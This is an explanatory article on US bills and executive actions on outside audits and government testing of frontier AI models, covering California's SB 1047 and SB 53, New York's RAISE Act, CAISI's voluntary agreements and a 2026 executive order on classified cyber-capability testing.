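# US bills requiring third-party access to evaluate frontier AI models

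## What the bills ask for, and what access evaluators have without them

The companies that build the most capable AI models do most of the safety testing on those models themselves and decide how much of the results to publish. Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states and in Congress have proposed bills that would let someone outside the company, either a private auditor or a government tester, check on safety. The bills differ a good deal in who that outsider is and what the company must show them.

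*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, makes the usual case that outside review could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal checks and bring in expertise the company lacks. The explainer also describes AI assessment as an open technical and policy problem. So a right to send in an evaluator doesn't settle much by itself, because a lot depends on what the evaluator may examine and what question they have to answer.

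### Terms the bills share

Most of the bills apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is a rough stand-in for capability, but a developer can count it. State legislators took the idea of a computing threshold from an executive order of President Biden's, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many bills also set a financial threshold, such as annual revenue or training cost, and put heavier duties on "large frontier developers" above it. The amount varies by bill.

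A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model, even without the developer's consent, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written set of protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047, the earliest of the bills, called this document a safety and security protocol. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, six of them state bills, and found that all nine require developers to keep such a document, assess the model's risks, reduce them, and publish the document. Developers may usually publish a redacted or summarized version to protect trade secrets.

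Most of the bills define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Some versions set the number of deaths at 100. Legislators are concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human direction and, in most bills, a loss of human control over the model. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would probably fall outside the definition. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

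### Three kinds of outside review

Suppose a developer's framework promises that before each release, staff will test whether the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company ran the test it promised, so a company that promised only a weak test passes by running it. The auditor looks for records, dates, scores and the name of whoever signed off.

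In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether that test was good enough. The testers may have had only an afternoon, or worked with a version of the model that refused most of their questions, or the company may have set its threshold for concern so high that no model would ever reach it. To find such faults, the assessor needs an independent view of what makes a good test and has to be able to defend it against the company's.

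In a government evaluation, a public agency tests the model or directs the testing. The agency's biologists would write their own questions and score the answers, regardless of the commitments in the framework. They could also draw on classified weapons knowledge, which few private auditors have.

Supporters of audits often compare them to financial audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a survey of the 2026 laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens AI auditors to the big accounting firms that audit company finances. The comparison works fairly well for compliance audits but less well for audits of adequacy, because accountants check the books against detailed standards that their profession already accepts. The Transparency Coalition itself says that the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the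 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most.

A legislature that wants adequacy assessments therefore has to set a standard for adequacy or appoint someone to set it. Some of the bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their models.

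### What an outsider might get to see

Access comes in degrees. The list runs from the least revealing to the most.

1. Public documents. Anyone can read the published framework and the reports that come out with new models. They set out what the developer promises and which results it chose to report. Reading them costs the company nothing, and what it redacted stays hidden.
2. Unredacted documents. The full framework and the internal test reports may contain the exact risk thresholds, the poor scores and the details of how the company guards its weights. A leak would hand trade secrets to competitors and, in the case of the security chapters, a plan of the defenses to a thief.
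3. Staff interviews and logs. Documents record what was supposed to happen. Logs can show whether a test ran, on which version of the model and how many times, and an engineer may mention the run that nobody wrote up. But logs can also contain customers' conversations and traces of unannounced products, and employees may fear for their jobs if they speak freely.
4. Queries to the model. Here the outsider stops relying on the company's tests and runs new ones. With the public version there is an ambiguity, though. When the model fails to help with a weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may have blocked an answer that it could have given. Testing also has its own hazard, since a successful test of this kind produces dangerous text.
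5. An unreleased version, possibly with its safeguards reduced or removed. This resolves much of the ambiguity, because the tester sees what the model can do when nothing holds it back. It also comes early enough for a bad result to change the decision to release. For the same reasons the access is sensitive: a leak would expose a future product, and a break-in at the tester's office could put a model that refuses nothing into the wrong hands.
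6. The weights. With a copy, an evaluator can study the model's internal workings, retrain it to see how easily the safeguards come off, and do all of this unobserved by the developer. The developer would be handing over the whole product. Nearly all the rules that CSIS compared require companies to protect weights from unauthorized access, so a law that sent copies out to auditors would pull against the security duties beside it.

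Many of these risks depend on whether material leaves the developer's premises. Developers may therefore place limits on auditors, called security protocols, such as on-site review, bans on copying and duties of confidentiality. These protocols make deeper access acceptable to the company, but if they are too strict, they can also stop auditors from doing their work.

An evaluator can have one of these kinds of access without the ones above it in the list. A compliance audit needs mainly unredacted documents, interviews and logs, and an auditor could finish one without querying the model. A government tester may receive an unreleased model with its safeguards off without learning what the company promised in its framework. An adequacy assessment is the most demanding of the three because the assessor has to compare the company's tests with what the model can do.

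### Access without a mandate

Illinois enacted an audit requirement in 2026, but no other state or federal law requires frontier developers to give private evaluators access. Developers who invite an evaluator voluntarily choose which one, and the two agree on which model the evaluator will see, for how long, and what it may publish. A developer that finds the requested terms too intrusive can decline them or choose another evaluator. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not change this arrangement. CSIS reports that, on this point, their final versions require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

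On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to set up internal controls, to partner with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and to have a board committee review the findings. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. For now, a company that skipped its audit would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

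The main government tester is a small unit within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains the change. The unit's agreements with developers predate it and use the earlier name.

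Those agreements are voluntary, but they cover much of the list and give CAISI more access than most private auditors could expect. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

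CAISI's access would let it test for more than its remit covers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page directs it toward "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples don't include loss of control, which most of the state bills cover, and the page doesn't mention a duty to review a company's framework. CAISI also needs the developer's consent unless the model's weights are already public, so American companies that keep their weights private can refuse. It could assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because anyone can download it.

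The unit is also fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the time, the unit had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, which limited what the public could learn from its evaluations. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in publishing in August. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring the unit more money.

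### What the June 2026 executive order changed

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered requiring government review before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on June 2 was much milder.

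Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Unlike the test in the state bills, this one depends on measured hacking ability and doesn't consider training compute.

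The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. That release may come well before the public one. The developer gets confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections for this access.

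The order added a second, classified track to federal testing. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber-defense agency lead it. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, has a consulting role, and the order never mentions CAISI. Developers are not required to submit models, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also contains nothing about private auditors or about checking a company's framework.

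It is hard to say how the track works in practice. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

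*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That goes beyond the order's text, but it isn't absurd, because the government has other ways to press a developer. On June 12, ten days after the order, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. A company might well treat a voluntary test as compulsory under those conditions. Outsiders can't tell whether the testing is voluntary in practice without seeing the framework.

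### Timeline of the bills

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, from which legislators had removed an audit clause that they added in July.
- September 2025: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce a federal bill for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy.
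- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, also without its original audit clause.
- 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, with annual independent audits.
- 2026: California legislators pass SB 813, on standards for IVOs, and AB 1405, on a state registry of AI auditors.
- 2026: Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act, which combines audits for large developers with licensed verifiers for the largest.

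## California SB 1047: an annual audit requirement, vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so its audit requirement never took effect. Illinois legislators later reused some of the requirement's wording in SB 315. The enrolled text, which both houses passed and sent to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

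### Which models the bill covered

The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the developer reasonably estimated that this computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company would also have counted as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so a startup that trained a covered model would have had the same duties as Google.

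From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the two computing thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation. The bill probably covered no existing models when legislators debated it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June 2024 staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models then were at roughly a tenth of the computing threshold.

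The bill called catastrophic risk "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

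### What the auditor would have checked

The bill required the auditor to check compliance with section 22603, which contained most of the developer's duties. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer was following it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

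An auditor can check much of this from records, but "reasonable care" is harder to assess. It is the usual standard in negligence law and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts mostly apply it after someone has been hurt, when they can examine the facts of the accident. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to apply it before any harm had occurred, to a kind of testing that has few accepted norms.

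This took the audit somewhat beyond a pure compliance audit. The developer in the earlier example, which spends only an afternoon on its promised biological weapons test, would pass an ordinary compliance audit. But SB 1047 required the testing procedure itself to take reasonable care to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, so an auditor could have reported the afternoon's work as a violation. The text would also have allowed a cautious auditor to read the requirement narrowly and confirm only that a procedure existed.

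The bill's most direct requirement to assess whether the protocol was adequate fell on the company. Each year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, including an assessment of the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm. The auditor would have checked that this assessment existed, but would have had no express duty to say whether it was right.

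### The audit clause, step by step

SB 1047 would have required each developer of a covered model to retain a third-party auditor every year, starting January 1, 2026. The bill did not tie the audit to a model's release, so a developer could have released a model in February and not had it audited until December.

The audit clause set few requirements for the auditor's independence or competence. The audit had to be "independent" and consistent with "best practices for auditors", but the text didn't define independence, require any qualifications, or stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer or selling it other services. The developer chose the auditor. Legislators were stricter with the state board that would have approved the audit rules, barring its members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

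The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules on the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. The rules had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, the federal unit that later became CAISI. But the agency would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue them, a year after the audit requirement began, so auditors might have had no state rules to follow in the first year.

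The bill required the developer to give the auditor "unredacted materials as necessary" for the audit. That clearly includes the full protocol and internal test reports, and probably logs. The clause doesn't mention staff interviews, queries to the model, unreleased versions or weights. An auditor could have argued that the model itself counts as "materials", and the agency might have settled the point in its rules. Otherwise, a developer that offered only documents would have had a decent case. The lack of a clear right to the model is odd, because the bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, which can't be done without the model.

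The clause also put no duty of confidentiality on the auditor and did not mention security protocols. The developer and the auditor would presumably have settled both matters in their contract.

The auditor then had to write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply;
- any violations found, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
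- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The bill let developers ignore the recommendations. It required them to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. Developers could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law makes confidential.

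The developer would have made the redactions itself, so it would have had a reason to remove too much. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, argued in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that audits would help keep developers honest about redactions. That is plausible for the safety protocol, which the auditor would have seen in full. For the audit report, the check would have been the Attorney General, who could have demanded the unredacted version. The public could not have obtained that version through a records request, because the bill exempted reports held by the Attorney General from the California Public Records Act.

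### Penalties

The Attorney General could sue a developer for a civil penalty based on C, the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training:

- first violation: at most 0.10 × C
- any later violation: at most 0.30 × C

If the computing power used to train a model cost $100 million, a court could have imposed at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These are roughly the lowest maximums that any developer of a newly trained model would have faced, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The calculation excluded spending on salaries, data and buildings.

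These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer would have owed no penalty merely for failing to hire an auditor. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the audit, but it is unclear how easily a court would have agreed. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the power to seek such orders as broad and open to overreach. Calvin said that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, and a missed audit may not meet that standard.

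The bill would have barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report. An auditor who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly would have faced a civil penalty even if nobody had been harmed. The penalty was capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. It would therefore have been easier to fine an auditor who falsified a report than a company that never commissioned one.

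The bill's penalty provisions were drafted a little carelessly. They single out auditors who violate paragraph (6), which covers publishing the report, but the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). This matters little, because a knowing misrepresentation is also an intentional violation. The $50,000 cap is a bigger problem. Read literally, it applies only to first violations of a separate section on operators of computing clusters, so the cap on an auditor's first offense is uncertain. The Legislature could have fixed both slips in a later bill.

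### How the audit became compulsory

The privacy committee's analysis gives 2028 as the start date for audits and the enrolled bill gives 2026, each correct for its version of the bill. The audit clause went through four main stages, which appear in that analysis, the July text on LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) page, and the digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

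| Version | What the developer had to do | Who set the rules for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June 18 committee hearing | Use outside auditors "as appropriate" | A new Frontier Model Division, through optional accreditation |
| June 20 | From 2028, get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model | The Division, through accreditation lasting three years |
| July 3 | From 2028, have an audit every year | The Division, through non-binding guidance |
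| August 19 and enrolled | From 2026, have an audit every year | The Government Operations Agency, through binding rules |

The June version of the bill gave auditors the most power. A developer could not release a model without a certificate, so an auditor could have held up a release by refusing to sign. Two weeks later, legislators replaced the certificate with a yearly report, which let auditors criticize a release but not stop it.

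In August, legislators brought the start of the audit requirement forward by two years, made the rules for auditors binding, and added the auditor's right to unredacted materials, the public copy of the report and penalties for auditors. But they also removed most of the threat of penalties for developers that skipped an audit. The July text allowed a penalty of 10 percent of the training compute cost for any violation from 2026 on, so a developer that skipped its audit in 2028 could have paid $10 million or more even if it had harmed no one. The August text required harm or an imminent threat before this penalty could apply.

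The reason for the date change is unclear. Calvin's overview of the August amendments covers the binding rules and the auditor penalties but does not mention the new start date. The date may have moved because the bill's civil penalties were also due to take effect in 2026.

### The Frontier Model Division and the board

Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside California's Department of Technology. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to give the Division new powers to accredit auditors and adjust the computing thresholds. The committee reasoned that the Division would now decide both who was subject to the law and how strictly to enforce it, and so needed supervision. It therefore moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier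 Models.

The Division was unpopular with developers. In July, Anthropic asked for the bill to rely more on deterrence and less on prescriptive rules enforced before any harm occurred. In its August letter, the company said the Division's guidance had been one of its main concerns because best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research. The August amendments abolished the Division. Calvin said this responded to people who worried about too much institutional overhead.

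Its most important remaining tasks went to the Government Operations Agency, which would have updated the computing thresholds, issued safety guidance and written the rules for auditors. The board remained, with nine members instead of five. The governor would have appointed five of them, subject to Senate confirmation, with one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two further members. Regulations and guidance would have needed the board's approval to take effect.

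The July text required the Division to review developers' yearly certifications, which included the latest audit report, and to publish a summary of its findings. Under the final version, the reports went to the Attorney General, who could read them but was not required to. No one in state government would have been responsible for comparing audits across companies or noticing if an auditor never found problems.

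### Votes, supporters and opponents

The bill passed every vote comfortably, though by smaller margins as the year went on. The Senate approved it 32–1 on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's vote-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Three Assembly committees then passed it 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. The first Senate vote came before the June amendments, so the 30–9 vote was the only time the full Senate voted on a compulsory audit.

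The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The California council of the Service Employees International Union and several AI safety research groups supported it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered support if legislators amended it. The California Chamber of Commerce and many trade associations opposed the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

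Most of the public argument was about parts of the bill other than the audit requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague requirements, harsh penalties and liability for what other people do with a model. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, predicted that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Both arguments appear in the June committee analysis, and neither mentions audits, partly because audits were still optional in the version these groups were criticizing.

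The later opposition was also broad. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the United States' lead in AI. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but told the Assembly speaker that the bill's underlying construction still had substantial problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its letter to Newsom, cited two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Citing them helped business groups show that the criticism didn't come only from industry.

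Anthropic made the most detailed comments on the audit clause. In its August letter, it judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It was uneasy about how the parts of the audit system would work together. The state's guidance on safety protocols would be non-binding, but its rules for auditors would be binding, and the auditors would measure compliance with duties as open-ended as "reasonable care". The state might therefore have used auditors to impose the detailed requirements it had given up imposing directly. Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not happen. It thought the audit requirement could lead to clear standards and a working audit profession if implemented well, but that audits might miss the core safety questions if it was implemented badly.

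This is a fair criticism of the drafting, and it comes from a company that would have been audited. But the same letter contains a good argument for audits. Anthropic pointed out that many developers already had safety plans, but the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to them. It also named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable while the science is changing.

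### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it would apply stringent standards to large models even for basic tasks. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and to adapt as the technology changes.

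Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

The veto message never mentions audits or auditors. Newsom may have had them in mind when he wrote of "stringent standards", but each of his reasons would apply equally to the same bill without an audit clause. The size threshold determined who needed a safety protocol as well as who needed an auditor, and the complaint about context concerns the scope of the whole bill. The audit clause was arguably one of the better parts of the bill on evidence and adaptability, because the state had to reissue its auditing rules every year and keep them consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which Newsom praised in the same message for its evidence-based approach.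 It would therefore be a mistake to read the veto as a judgment against outside audits.

Some supporters doubted Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, accepted that the governor might have made a political calculation after heavy lobbying, but did "not buy for a second" that he found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. This doubt has some merit, since a bill that also covered small models would have burdened many more companies, which the bill's opponents were not asking for. Newsom's second objection also resembles one the California Chamber of Commerce had made in June, that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications".

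Supporters could partly answer Newsom's point about small models, because the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the computing threshold if smaller models proved dangerous. But the $100 million cost test would have stayed, so the bill would still have missed a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch. Newsom was right about that gap, and the privacy committee's staff had already noted in June that the Legislature might need to change the test if training became cheaper. His point about context is weaker for the harms that the bill addressed, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

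The Legislature did not override the veto. When he announced it, Newsom said he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to design a policy framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

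## California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: audit clauses removed before passage

The frontier AI safety laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 do not require outside audits, although earlier versions of both bills did. California legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 less than two months after adding it. New York's RAISE Act had an audit requirement when it was introduced in March, but legislators removed it in June, about six months before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill.

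### What the California working group recommended

Newsom's working group on frontier models published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group did not endorse a particular bill, but it argued for third-party risk assessment in passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted in its July analysis of SB 53.

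The working group argued that transparency is limited because developers can publish only what they know, and it thought that developers alone could not fully understand such a new technology or its risks. It saw three advantages in outside testers. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. Their backgrounds are more varied, so they may notice problems that a company's staff would miss. They are also independent, which the group described as "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

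That last phrase describes a stricter standard than any audit clause in these two bills. The working group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", and an auditor that the developer chooses and pays looks a lot like the latter. The points about numbers and variety also give little support to an annual audit by one hired firm. They better support letting many researchers test models without fear of being sued or losing access. Legislators could fairly cite the report in favor of outside checking, but it gives weaker support to the kind of audit they wrote.

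People who commented on the group's March draft said that the market for evaluators was immature, evaluation standards were lacking, and evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The first two problems are reasons to delay an audit requirement, but the third is more a reason to pass a law on access.

### The audit that SB 53 gained in July

SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the committee. At the July 16 hearing, Senator Wiener agreed to add one. The committee argued that the public should not let developers evaluate themselves. It accepted that there were too few qualified auditors but thought government could help create a market for them, so it delayed the requirement until January 1, 2030.

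From then on, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. At this stage a large developer was a company that had trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and had annual revenue over $100 million. The auditor had two questions to answer:

1. Had the developer substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol during the past year, and where had it failed to?
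2. Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?

This was a compliance audit, narrower than SB 1047's because it left out the duty of reasonable care. A company that promises only "appropriate" testing can hardly break its promise, but the second question would have let the auditor report that the promise was too vague to check. The committee also hoped for auditors who could evaluate whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but the clause didn't require this.

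The clause required the developer to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. That would have covered the unredacted protocol and probably internal test records. The clause did not mention the model itself, and an auditor checking only compliance would have struggled to show that querying it was necessary. It also set no confidentiality terms for auditors and did not define independence. Its competence requirements were stricter than SB 1047's, since the audit team had to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

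The public would have learned very little from the results. The developer would have kept the audit report for five years, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to publish a redacted version. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days, and the bill exempted these summaries from public records requests. The Attorney General would have published anonymized and combined findings once a year, so readers could not have told which company had failed its audit.

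A developer that knowingly skipped the audit could have faced a penalty of up to $100,000 if skipping it created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. That is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for any company the clause covered. A developer that missed the audit by mistake could have faced at most $10,000, and nothing for a first violation that it fixed within 30 days of notice. These penalties were small, but under SB 1047 most missed audits would have carried none.

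### How SB 53 lost the audit

The committee passed the amended bill 10–0. The September 5 version no longer included the audit requirement. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the audit first among many cuts. Legislators had also raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

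The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, as did two other trade groups, the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Their stated reasons were these:

- The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that detailed protocols would burden startups and expose business secrets.
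- The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.
- The same coalition objected in July to publishing cybersecurity practices in detail, which it compared to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. In September it called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

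The July letters addressed a text that had no audit clause, and the September letter, as the committee quoted it, doesn't discuss the one that legislators had just removed. Opponents may well have objected to audits in private, and the doubts about an immature market were already on record. The committee's account supports the conclusion that legislators gave up the audit as part of a wider concession to industry, but it doesn't identify who asked for that. The audit was probably easy to give up because the first one was more than four years away.

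Anthropic supported the September version, writing in its letter that SB 53 put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure requirements. The committee had used the same phrase in July to argue for audits. The committee's reading was better, because outsiders can learn from a published framework what a company has promised, but they can't compare the promise with the company's internal records.

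### The RAISE Act's successive texts

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act as matching bills, A6453 and S6953. Bores said AI companies should be required to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The bill that the legislature passed did not include the third-party review or the protection for employees.

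| Text | Annual outside audit | Maximum penalty, first and later violations |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, March 27, 2025 | Yes | 5% and 15% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models |
| Print A, June 3, 2025 | Very probably | Probably $10 million and $30 million |
| Print B, June 9, 2025, passed June 12 | No | $10 million and $30 million |
| Governor's amendments, 2026 | No | $1 million and $3 million |

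The March text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Its audit clause closely follows SB 1047's, including the auditor's access to unredacted materials and the redacted public report. Neither bill defines auditor independence. Unlike SB 1047, the New York bill does not direct any agency to write rules for auditors.

New York's audit clause was stronger than its Californian model in two ways. Its penalties did not depend on harm, so a developer that had spent $1 billion on training computation could have owed up to $50 million for a first missed audit. The audit requirement would also have started soon after the law took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. As under SB 1047, the auditor would have gone a little beyond checking compliance, because the developer's duties under review included implementing "appropriate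 safeguards" and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the bill reached Governor Hochul. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) attributes the removal to an earlier amendment. Open States, a database of state legislation, lists two amended versions in June. The second, print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit clause.

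The RAISE Act's audit requirement most likely survived until June 9, three days before the bill passed. In July, the California committee described a version of the bill with independent audits, fines of $10 million and $30 million, and separate $10,000 fines for violating its whistleblower rules. That description doesn't match the March text, which set the main fines as percentages, or print B, which has no whistleblower section. The committee's footnote cites print A. The committee, which cited New York's audit requirement as a reason to add its own, was therefore relying on a clause that New York legislators had already deleted.

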